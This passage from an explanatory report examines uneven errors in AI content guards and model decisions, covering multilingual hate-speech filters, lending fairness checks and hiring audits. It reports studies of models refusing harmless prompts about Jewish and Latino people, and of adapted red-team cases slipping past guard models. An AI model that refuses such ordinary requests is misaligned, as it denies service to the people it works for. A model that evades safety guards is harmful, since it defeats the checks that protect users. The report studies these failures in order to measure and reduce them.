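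*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists content risks specific to the sector. The team, most of whom work at Bloomberg, ran open-source guardrails on data from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The guardrails failed to detect most of the risks on the list. This doesn't contradict the 86% that Granite Guardian caught in the other study, because the two teams defined financial risk and collected their cases differently. A bank therefore can't take a "finance" score from one benchmark as evidence about its own rules.

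Even within one benchmark, a guard's average score for a field can hide large gaps between risk categories. On the cases drawn from the Treasury's guidance, a guard built on GPT-4o caught every violation in some categories but only 30% of those in another. The lender would need results for each rule it has to enforce.

All 19 guards date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well cover more topics. Broader coverage would not be enough, because the 2026 benchmark SafePyramid shows that recent models still struggle with policies whose rules interact. Defences that pass fixed tests have also failed against adversaries who adapt. In Kang and colleagues' study, the five strongest guards all caught a set of cases, but adapted versions of those cases got past WildGuard 20% of the time and the larger Granite model 93% of the time.

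### Hate speech in eleven languages

A guard can cover the right topic and still serve some people much worse than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages, using public test cases that native speakers had written or checked. One set of cases contains implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults. The other contains harmless sentences that look like hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

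The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model unrelated to the benchmark of almost the same name. The table covers three systems and six languages. In each cell, the first number is the share of harmless sentences flagged, and the second is the share of implicit hate missed.

| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
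|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% / 60.7% | 26.2% / 8.6% | 60.7% / 0.7% |
| Spanish | 36.5% / 62.9% | 30.5% / 9.3% | 63.5% / 4.3% |
| German | 30.6% / 83.4% | 31.0% / 15.9% | 65.4% / 5.5% |
| Polish | 13.6% / 85.0% | 31.1% / 18.6% | 63.9% / 2.9% |
| Arabic | 4.3% / 100% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 69.0% / 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0% / 100% | 19.9% / 77.1% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

All three systems protect Hindi speakers least, even though their false alarm rates are lowest for Hindi. Many people write informal Hindi in Latin letters, but the word list's Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, so it matches nothing. Qwen3Guard flags 19.9% of the harmless Hindi sentences and only 22.9% of the hateful ones, so its flags barely distinguish between the two.

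PolyGuard flags more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and its miss rate there is almost three times as high as in any language except Hindi. Arabic speakers using a service that relies on it would be more likely to have an innocent message blocked and more likely to receive a hateful one.

Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system separates the two sets, independently of any threshold, using AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Across nine languages, the average AUC was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. A platform that upgraded because of the average gain would mostly help users whom the old model already served better.

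Native speakers who had labelled the same cases reached accuracies between 0.70 and 0.99, depending on the language, on a scale comparable with AUC. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful, so the human standard was unusually low.

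Sabadin and colleagues tested all three guard models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. The harmless sentences were also designed to resemble harmful ones, and PolyGuard would surely flag far less than 60% of ordinary messages. Both problems affect the overall error rates more than the differences between languages, since the task was similar in all eleven. The differences are still imprecise, because the implicit hate in each language comes from only about 20 sentence templates. The researchers run or advise a company that develops moderation systems of the kind they favour, although they tested none of its products.

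### Sentences that mention identity groups

Guards also flag texts in the same language at different rates depending on whom the texts mention. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters that developers use to clean training data and three guard models on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table shows how often each guard flagged sentences about different groups.

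| Guard | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are high partly because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four training-data filters had already flagged. Qwen3Guard's rates also include "controversial" verdicts as alarms. On ordinary text, all the rates would be much lower, and the gaps might differ too.

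It is also unclear how much of each gap is error. The sentences about women and men are not matched, and web pages may mention women more often in sexual contexts that a policy forbids. In the most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, against 26.2% for other regions. But a blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, so the guard may have reacted to sexual content in which the region was incidental. A paired test that changed only the group's name would show whether the guard was reacting to the group or to the rest of the sentence.

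Human judgments give some evidence that many of the alarms were mistaken. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text that a guard had flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence explaining how people scrape a wart to examine it, which Qwen3Guard had marked as controversial. However, Stranisci and colleagues oversampled cases on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove the text altogether rather than whether it broke a particular guard's policy, so the 91.3% is not an estimate of the share of a guard's alarms that are false in use.

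### Refusals set off by identity words

Trained-in refusals can have the same fault as external filters. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of English prompts and used other language models to label the answers. In one prompt, a person proud to be Jewish called Judaism "my heritage and my identity". Llama-3-8B refused to respond, saying that a reply might seem discriminatory.

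The later Llama-3.1-8B had a similar problem. On one benchmark, it refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. Such refusals are meant to protect a group, but they deny service to its members and to anyone else who wants to talk about them.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people least from harmful content, but their figures give this little support. Airavata, a small Indian model, produced harmful content for 9.0% of hostile prompts about mental disability, its worst result for any group. Most of the other models did worst on a different group. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for instance, did worst on prompts about Jewish people (0.59%) and best on those about mental disability (0.05%).

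Differences this small also depend on which model labels the answers. One judge model flagged harmful content in 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to hostile prompts, and another flagged it in 1.12%. That gap is larger than any difference between groups in the first judge's labels for Llama-3.1-8B. The two judges' labels for refusals matched closely, so the evidence about wrongly refused prompts is much firmer, though it comes from older models and a current one may refuse far less.

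### Why the errors are uneven

These errors occur partly because guards learn to treat certain words as signs of harm. The word list in Sabadin and colleagues' test caught implicit hate largely through terms such as "gay" and "black", and the same terms caused its false alarms. Models trained on examples can learn similar shortcuts. Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program. In the web-text audit, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed moderately well with the blocklist of sexual words (kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), although both guards are supposed to judge whole sentences.

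Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier test of four English hate-speech detection systems, two of them commercial. The test included slurs that members of a group use about themselves with affection or pride. The systems correctly judged only about 18% to 40% of these uses to be harmless, yet they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. The likely reason is that training data contain many examples of friendly swearing and very few of friendly slurs.

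More training data won't help if the labels are biased, because the classifier will learn to reproduce the bias. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators labeled fewer of these tweets offensive.

When a classifier scores languages differently, a single threshold can produce mostly misses in one language and mostly false alarms in another. The toxicity classifier in the eleven-language test gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, and the threshold was 0.5 for both. It missed 54.3% of the implicit hate in French but only 24.6% in Portuguese, where it flagged 57.8% of the harmless sentences. The classifier was poor at telling hate from harmless text in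 both languages.

### How equal accuracy hides unequal errors

Many evaluations report overall accuracy, which can hide all of this. Suppose the lender's input filter screens the free-text paragraph on each application for abuse of staff. The lender checks 1,000 paragraphs from each of two language communities, and 100 in each set are abusive.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive paragraphs missed | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
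| Harmless paragraphs blocked | 20 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Total errors | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |

The filter is 95% accurate for both communities, but it blocks 5.0% of polite applicants in community B and only 2.2% in community A. Polite applicants from B are therefore more than twice as likely to have their applications held up. Staff who read applications from A receive six times as much abuse as those who read applications from B. Reporting wrongly blocked applicants and missed abuse separately for each community would reveal both problems.

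### What it costs to adjust a filter

Vendors can fairly reply that thresholds and training data are adjustable. There is also evidence that a model can keep both kinds of error low. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refuse harmless prompts and how often they comply with harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.2% of the harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.7% and complied with 11.7%. Better training could therefore reduce wrongful refusals for some users without exposing others to more harm.

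Moving the threshold of an existing guard takes less work than retraining it, but reducing false alarms for community B would also let more abuse through. On a social platform, the people exposed to that abuse may belong to community B themselves. A stricter setting, however, can flag most harmless text. When Sabadin and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as alarms, the small version flagged between 78% and 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the eleven languages.

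A separate threshold for each language avoids imposing one group's trade-off on everyone, and a service can usually detect the language from the text. Separate thresholds by ethnicity or religion would again risk disparate treatment. Even a language-specific threshold can't help much if the guard barely distinguishes hateful text from harmless text. In Hindi, PolyGuard flags 60.0% of implicit hate and 56.7% of harmless sentences. A stricter or looser threshold would raise or lower both rates together, so Hindi speakers would still have a filter that is close to guessing.

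Setting and checking thresholds also takes a lot of labelled text. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, an evaluator needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting that one language's error rate is ten percentage points higher. Detecting a gap of five points takes about 800. Harmful and harmless cases each require these numbers, so a service in eleven languages would need 4,400 cases for the coarser check and 17,600 for the finer one. Native speakers should write or validate the cases, because machine translations don't show how people write.

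Small samples can also make a guard seem to work better in some languages than others when it doesn't. If a guard has the same 10% error rate in ten languages and an evaluator tests 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average through chance alone. A deployer that adjusted its thresholds after every such result would be reacting to chance, and could create real differences between languages.

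Retraining can raise a guard model's average score while making it worse at something it used to do well. Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on Instagram's rules. The average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first generation to 0.605 in the fourth, with large gains on misinformation and cybersecurity. But the hate speech score fell from a peak of 0.777 in the third generation to 0.734 in the fourth. A deployer that installs a new version for its wider coverage therefore also has to repeat the old tests for every group it serves.

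The lender may never collect enough cases to set a reliable threshold for a language that few of its applicants use. It could send doubtful messages to an employee who reads that language, as Sabadin and colleagues recommend. But a guard that misses 77% of implicit hate does not flag most of it as doubtful, so the employee would also have to read a sample of the messages the guard passed.

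## Why checking one output at a time cannot detect discrimination

Even a filter that judged every letter correctly, in every language, would miss the gap in the opening section's example, where the lender's model approved 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 45% from another. The argument that no such filter can rule out disparate impact has three premises:

1. The filter's verdict on a case depends only on that case, meaning the application, the decision and the letter.
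2. Disparate impact is a property of many decisions together, since it starts from a difference between groups' rates.
3. Two sets of decisions can consist entirely of letters that the filter passes and still differ in whom they turn down.

If all three conditions hold, the filter can return the same results whether or not the decisions are skewed, so a clean record does not rule out disparate impact.

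For the third premise, suppose that 300 files are borderline, 150 from each group, and that the filter would pass either a polite approval or a polite refusal for any of them. If one version of the model approves 75 borderline applicants from each group, and another approves all 150 from the first group and none from the second, the filter passes all 300 letters in both cases.

This premise would not hold if the lender used a filter that accepts only one decision per file, for example "refuse if and only if debt payments exceed 40% of income". But then the filter would make the decisions and the model would only write the letters. The filter still would not show the gap in approval rates between groups. That gap depends on the share of applicants in each group who exceed 40%, so the same rule could produce equal approval rates in one town and very unequal rates in another.

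A filter that checks one output at a time can find some discrimination, but it can't show that there is none. For example, a letter that says "we do not lend to members of your church" is evidence of disparate treatment by itself, and a filter can catch it.

### Stated reasons and missing names

A filter that checks the reasons in each letter still can't detect discrimination. It can't tell from the text whether a stated reason is the true one, as explained in the section on guarantees, and even true reasons don't rule out discrimination. The model could refuse applicants from one group because of high debt, truthfully say so each time, and approve applicants from the other group with the same debt. Someone would have to compare the files to find the inconsistency.

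Another proposal, removing names and ethnicity before the model receives the file, can still leave groups with different approval rates. Suppose the model approves 60% of applicants from most postcodes but 40% from certain others, where 20% of group A and 70% of group B live. It approves 56% of group A (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%) and 46% of group B, with no information about ethnicity except the address. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes the same point about its formal model, in which the scoring rule has no access to a person's group but can still be biased between groups. In the extreme case, no two people from different groups have the same features, so the features identify the group perfectly.

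### Running the same case twice

The first premise doesn't hold if the guard runs a paired test on the live case. Before the refusal of the van loan goes out, the guard resubmits the application with a different surname and with "Korean church" changed to "church". If the model now approves the loan, the trait probably affected the decision.

A paired test detects only the effect of what it changes. If both versions of an application have the same address, a model that marks down applicants from that neighbourhood will refuse both. The test could change the address too, but income, schooling and work history also differ between neighbourhoods, and after enough changes the second version describes a different applicant. Paired tests therefore detect disparate treatment much better than disparate impact.

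Checking whether a different name would change the model's decision takes at least one extra call to the model, and usually many more, because its answers vary. If the model approves a borderline file 60% of the time whatever the name, two runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) even without discrimination. If changing the name instead raises the chance of approval from 45% to 60%, the guard would have to run each version about 173 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on that one file. An auditor can do this for a few dozen files, but a lender could hardly do it for every application.

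### The four-fifths rule

Checking for disparate impact requires counting decisions. The best-known check is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, which American agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of adverse impact. If an employer's model selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, the ratio is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, which fails.

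The ratio takes no account of chance, so analysts often add a significance test. With selection rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, group sizes *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub>, and an overall selection rate *p*,

*z* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>)).

If both groups really had the same chance of selection, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

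| Applicants per group | Selected from A and B | Ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 and 9 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 60 and 45 | 0.75 | 2.12 |
| 1,000 | 600 and 450 | 0.75 | 6.72 |

With 20 applicants per group, the gap could easily be luck. If a model decided each application by coin toss, groups of 20 would fail the four-fifths rule about 46% of the time, and groups of 100 about 11% of the time. A monitor that applied the rule every week to a small employer would often raise false alarms. With very large groups, the two tests can disagree in the opposite direction. If a model selects 60% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 58% of 10,000 from another, *z* is 2.9 but the ratio is 0.97, so the difference is almost certainly real but well within the rule.

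The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers remain liable for disparate impact under the statute itself, so they still need some way to measure it.

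### How many cases a fairness check needs

Detecting a gap in approval rates between two groups takes fewer decisions than measuring it accurately. If the rates are near 50%, estimating the gap to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 4,800 decisions per group.

An auditor who can choose which cases to submit may need fewer. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, trained two small models to imitate the system under audit. Both had to match all the scores collected so far, but one was trained to make the gap between groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The gap was the difference in AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy used for hate speech in the previous section. The auditor then queried the system with the texts on which the two models disagreed most.

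On a hate speech classifier, this method needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. The reduction is probably smaller in most audits, because Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately made that classifier very biased. When they tested GPT-4.1-mini on guessing professions from biographies, the method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. The method also requires the correct answer and the person's group for every text. A monitor on live traffic can't use it to save time, because it can't choose which applicants arrive.

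Checking more outputs doesn't help if the sample is unrepresentative. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, divided a set of public comments among 20 simulated auditors, each of whom estimated the difference between two groups' rates. When the auditors had similar data, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14. When their data differed most, that span was 1.81 out of a possible 2, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Adding up all the auditors' counts gives the correct figure for the combined data, but averaging their 20 estimates doesn't.

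Combined figures can also point the opposite way from their parts, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose the lender offers two products:

| Product | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 64 of 80 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Unsecured loans | 6 of 20 (30%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| Both | 70 of 100 (70%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

Group B is approved more often for each product but much less often overall, because most of its members apply for unsecured loans, which the lender usually refuses. If they prefer unsecured loans, the separate rates describe the model more fairly, but if the lender's website steers them there, the overall gap is the one that matters. Someone has to investigate why the groups apply for different products, because the counts don't show the reason.

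### Fairness shields

A monitor reports a gap after it has opened. A fairness shield acts earlier, reversing some decisions as the model makes them to keep the gap within a limit. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) designed one for a fixed number of decisions, such as the lender's next 100. To limit the difference in approval rates, the shield needs only four running counts: the number of applicants and the number of approvals in each group.

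The program prepares its choices in advance by working backwards:

1. It gives every possible set of final counts a cost of zero if the gap is within the limit, and an infinite cost if it isn't.
2. It moves back one applicant. For each set of counts and each kind of applicant who might come next, it compares following the model's recommendation with reversing it, which carries a penalty *c*, and keeps the cheaper option.
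3. It repeats this until it reaches the start of the run.

If *v* is the lowest expected cost from a given set of counts, and θ(*x*) is the probability that the next applicant is of kind *x*, then

*v* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> θ(*x*) min{*v*(follow), *v*(reverse) + *c*}.

Preparing the shield for a run of 100 decisions took about one second. The shield guarantees that every run of that length ends with the gap within the limit, whatever the model recommends. This is always achievable, because a shield that approved everybody would leave no gap. If the lender's estimate of who will apply is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the shield may reverse more decisions than necessary.

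In tests on standard datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, models without a shield exceeded the limit on approval rates in 44% of cases, while models with a shield never did. With a limit of 10 percentage points, the shield reduced accuracy by less than nine points. Enforcing equal opportunity, which means equal approval rates among the people who truly qualify, reduced accuracy far more, by over 50 points on German credit records. It also requires knowing the true outcome after each decision, which a lender never learns for the people it refuses.

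The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a second run. Suppose 10 people from group A and 90 from group B apply in the first quarter, and the lender refuses them all. In the second quarter, 90 from A and 10 from B apply, and the lender approves them all. The two groups have equal approval rates in each quarter, but over the half-year the lender approved 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Cano and colleagues prove that reusing the same shield is safe if both groups appear equally often in every period. A version that recalculates each period from the full history has a weaker condition, which is that enough people from each group appear. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the guarantee for repeated periods holds only with a confidence that depends on who applies.

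The main legal difficulty is that the shield has to base decisions on each person's group. Say the approval rates of two groups may differ by at most 10 percentage points, and after 99 decisions the lender has approved 30 of 50 applicants from group A and 24 of 49 from group B, a gap of 11 points. If the last applicant is from group B, the shield must approve the loan, which makes the gap exactly 10 points. If the last applicant is from group A, it must refuse, which makes the gap 9.8 points. In both cases, the model's recommendation and the applicant's finances make no difference. The refused applicant from group A would have a strong complaint of disparate treatment. A lender could avoid this by using the counts only to detect a gap, then finding the criterion that causes it and changing that criterion for everyone, but this would not guarantee that the gap stays within the limit.

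*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a newer, gentler design that reverses decisions at random, with a probability that grows with the imbalance. In one example, an advertising platform should show two companies' adverts equally often. The shield reverses a decision that would worsen the imbalance with probability 4(*m* − 0.5)², where *m* is the first company's share so far. That is 4% when the share is 60%, and 36% when it is 80%. With a suitable formula, the running share stays within a tolerated range with high probability and eventually settles at the target. The guarantee about the range starts only after enough decisions. With four candidates, for example, no shield can produce an acceptance rate between 60% and 70%.

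In a comparison over 500 decisions, the energy shield ended with an average gap of 2.6 percentage points after about 25 reversals. The earlier shield that recalculates each period ended at 7.2 points after about six reversals, because it is designed only to keep the gap within its 15-point limit. If the model's behaviour drifts in unknown ways, the energy shield can still keep the measure inside a range but can't guarantee that it will reach the target. The energy shield also uses group membership and adds a coin toss that an applicant may find hard to accept.

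### Which kind of equality to enforce

Every check on a set of decisions needs a definition of fairness, and some popular definitions conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues consider scores that estimate a probability, such as the chance that an applicant will default, and three conditions:

- Calibration: among people with a score of 20%, 20% default, in each group separately.
- Balance for defaulters: people who will default have the same average score in both groups.
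- Balance for repayers: people who will repay have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that all three can hold only if the groups have equal default rates or the score predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* that of repayers. In a group with default rate *p*, the average score is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, and calibration makes this equal to *p*. Rearranging gives

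*y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*).

If both balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. The equation can then hold for two different values of *p* only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conditions can't all hold approximately unless one of the two exceptions approximately holds. The theorem applies to scores from human experts as well as algorithms.

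Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. It follows from the opening section's formula for precision, solved for the false-alarm rate *f*:

*f* = *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*,

where *r* is recall and *v* is precision. If two groups have the same *r* and *v* but different *p*, they must have different false-alarm rates, unless precision is perfect or the system catches nobody. Suppose the lender refuses everyone its model expects to default:

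| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 200 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Defaulters refused (recall) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Refused applicants who would default (precision) | 150 of 250 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Good payers refused (false alarms) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 200 of 600 (33.3%) |

The lender can correctly say that a refusal means the same thing in both groups, and a reliable applicant from group B can correctly reply that the lender is almost three times as likely to turn them away as a reliable applicant from group A. The same disagreement arose over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer showed that a high score was about equally predictive for Black and white defendants, while journalists at ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants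 were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score that was equally predictive for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

Equal recall and equal precision can coexist, as the table illustrates and *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, so the theorems don't rule out every combination of measures. They also don't determine which measure to give up. The approval rates in the table are 75% and 50%, so this lender would also fail a four-fifths test. A shield that equalised approval rates would have to refuse more good payers from group A or approve more defaulters from group B.

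The data available to a lender also limit which fairness measure it can use. It can compare approval rates without knowing any outcomes. In hiring, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), equal precision means that the people hired from each group turn out equally well, which an employer can check from staff records. False-alarm rates depend on the outcomes of rejected applicants, which are unknown. A policy that says only "decisions must be fair" leaves the choice of measure to whoever configures the monitor.

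### How the design of a test changes the result

Audits of language models have disagreed about whether they favour or penalise minorities, sometimes for the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) shows that the test format can produce such disagreements. The benchmark has 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, in which only the name indicates race and gender. Fourteen models rated requests one at a time, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them.

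When rating claimants individually, the models slightly favoured minorities, with Black claimants scoring 0.09 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale. When ranking claimants, they placed Asian claimants slightly behind white ones. The typical model always divided money equally between requests that were identical except for the names, but it did so in only 2% of the tests for race when each name came with a different story, which made the comparison less obvious.

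| Average gap in dollars | Identical requests | Different stories |
|---|---|---|
| Race | $36 | $121 |
| Gender | $25 | $102 |

The disguised gaps are three to four times larger, although still small compared with the effect of the story. For example, claimants whose troubles came from something like drinking received $795 more if they mentioned taking steps to recover. Some of the increase may be noise. The averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so random variation alone makes them positive, and answers to different stories vary more than equal splits do. Lukk suggests that the models may recognise the obvious comparison as a test, or may have learned to treat such prompts in a particular way. An equal split is also the right answer to identical requests. A guard that shows a model both versions of an application side by side will probably find too little discrimination, a problem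 it can avoid by submitting them separately.

The choice of cases matters as much as the format. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of emergency calls and asked them to assign each call a priority from 1 to 5. Each of the 15 calls had two versions that differed only in a cue about religion, gender or race, such as whether the caller mentioned a turban. Every model classified each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, with small changes to the caller's opening and closing words.

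In six calls about violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the cue moved the average priority by 0.015 levels. In the other nine, such as one about a man loitering near a monument, it moved the average by 0.207 levels. All 34 shifts of half a level or more were in those nine calls, even though the prompt told the models to judge only the incident. Guey and colleagues seem to have grouped the calls after seeing the results, which makes the contrast look more certain than it is. But it is plausible that the cue matters more when the call is ambiguous, because a model has more room to choose a priority for an unattended bag than for a stabbing.

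A Muslim cue raised the average priority of the call about an abandoned bag and lowered that of the call about the man at the monument, so an average over both calls would hide much of the effect. Gender cues had about twice as much effect in Mandarin as in English, and race cues had about twice as much in English as in Mandarin.

This suggests the lender should concentrate audits on borderline files. Suppose one application in ten is borderline, and the model approves one group 10 percentage points more often on those but both groups equally often on the rest. The overall gap is then only one point. With approval rates near 50%, an auditor would need about 39,000 random applications per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, but only about 390 per group if all were borderline.

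## Hiring: what alignment, instructions and internal edits do to selection decisions

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can guard against unequal selection by relying on the developer's training, adding an anti-bias instruction, altering the model's internal activity, or removing names before the model reads the application. Researchers have evaluated all four, mostly with paired tests that change a candidate's name or a stated trait.

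### How alignment changes the choice of candidate

Developers first train a base model to continue ordinary text. They then align it by training it further on curated examples and human preferences so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. Comparing a base model with its aligned version shows how alignment affects hiring decisions.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) made that comparison for ten pairs of models, in a test of 20 aligned and nine base models. The test covered 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of American employment. For each one, the researchers generated 100 candidates, drawing their education, experience and skills from public labour data. Each résumé had eight versions, with a block near the top stating whether the candidate was male or female, Black or white, and disabled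 or not. Every model made 70,800 choices between two different candidates.

The two candidates differed in qualifications as well as traits, so Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects:

log(*P*(select *i*) / *P*(select *j*)) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> β<sub>*d*</sub>Δ*d* + qualifications + order of presentation.

Here Δ*d* is the difference between the candidates on trait *d*, and β<sub>*d*</sub> is the weight of that trait. For aligned models, the weight of being female was 0.119. Since e<sup>0.119</sup> is about 1.13, these models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, or in about 53 of every 100 such choices. They selected Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. All 20 aligned models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates while others favoured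 non-disabled ones.

The table gives the results for the ten matched pairs. The last two columns show the weight of each trait divided by the weight of one year of education.

| Trait | Selection by base models | Selection by aligned models | Years of education, base | Years of education, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 2.6% more often | 13.5% more often | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Black | 1.9% more often | 10.1% more often | 0.9 | 1.0 |
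| Disabled | 3.4% less often | 8.3% less often | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the disability penalty. But the base models chose almost at random, and alignment also made every qualification count three to five times as much. Measured in equivalent years of education, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly changed, and the disability penalty shrank. Alignment made these traits matter more to a candidate's chances, but there is little sign that they came to matter more relative to qualifications. No employer would screen applicants with a base model, so the useful question is whether developers could align models so that only qualifications gain weight.

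Wang and colleagues' main benchmark for human employers combines 169 experiments in which researchers sent out fictitious applications. Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones, disabled applicants received 41% fewer, and women received 4% more than men. On this evidence, the models reverse the racial gap, greatly reduce the disability penalty and enlarge the advantage for women. The size of the contrast between models and employers is uncertain, because one large experiment at Fortune 500 companies found a racial gap of only about 9%, and because an employer can call back both applicants, while the models had to choose one.

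### Why disability fares worst

Wang and colleagues trace the disability penalty partly to alignment data. They could examine that data only for the Olmo-3 models, whose developer publishes it. Of 110,295 safety examples, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The gap was wider among examples that argue for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

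This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it directly by adding examples about disability, aligning the model again and checking whether the penalty shrinks. The evidence from inside the models is mixed. In the larger Olmo-3 model, alignment shifted the effect of the disability label slightly against the candidate at the final layer, but slightly in the candidate's favour when averaged over all layers.

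Aligned models can also disadvantage people by caste. In *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), five families of models rated real profiles from an Indian matrimonial site, with caste and income changed. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Scores fell as the distance between castes grew, with a further penalty for Dalits, the group at the bottom of the hierarchy. Naik and colleagues asked the models to judge social acceptance and marital stability from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a given caste, so some of the ratings may accurately predict other people's prejudice. A matchmaking service that ranked profiles by these ratings would still pass that prejudice on to its users.

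### Names instead of stated traits

Real résumés seldom have a block stating the applicant's race and disability, and adding one may draw the model's attention to traits it would otherwise overlook. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) found that Claude 2 favoured non-white people much less when only a name indicated their race than when the prompt stated it.

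*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to invite a candidate to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of résumés that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited candidates with white names more often, by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one model represents the older generation.

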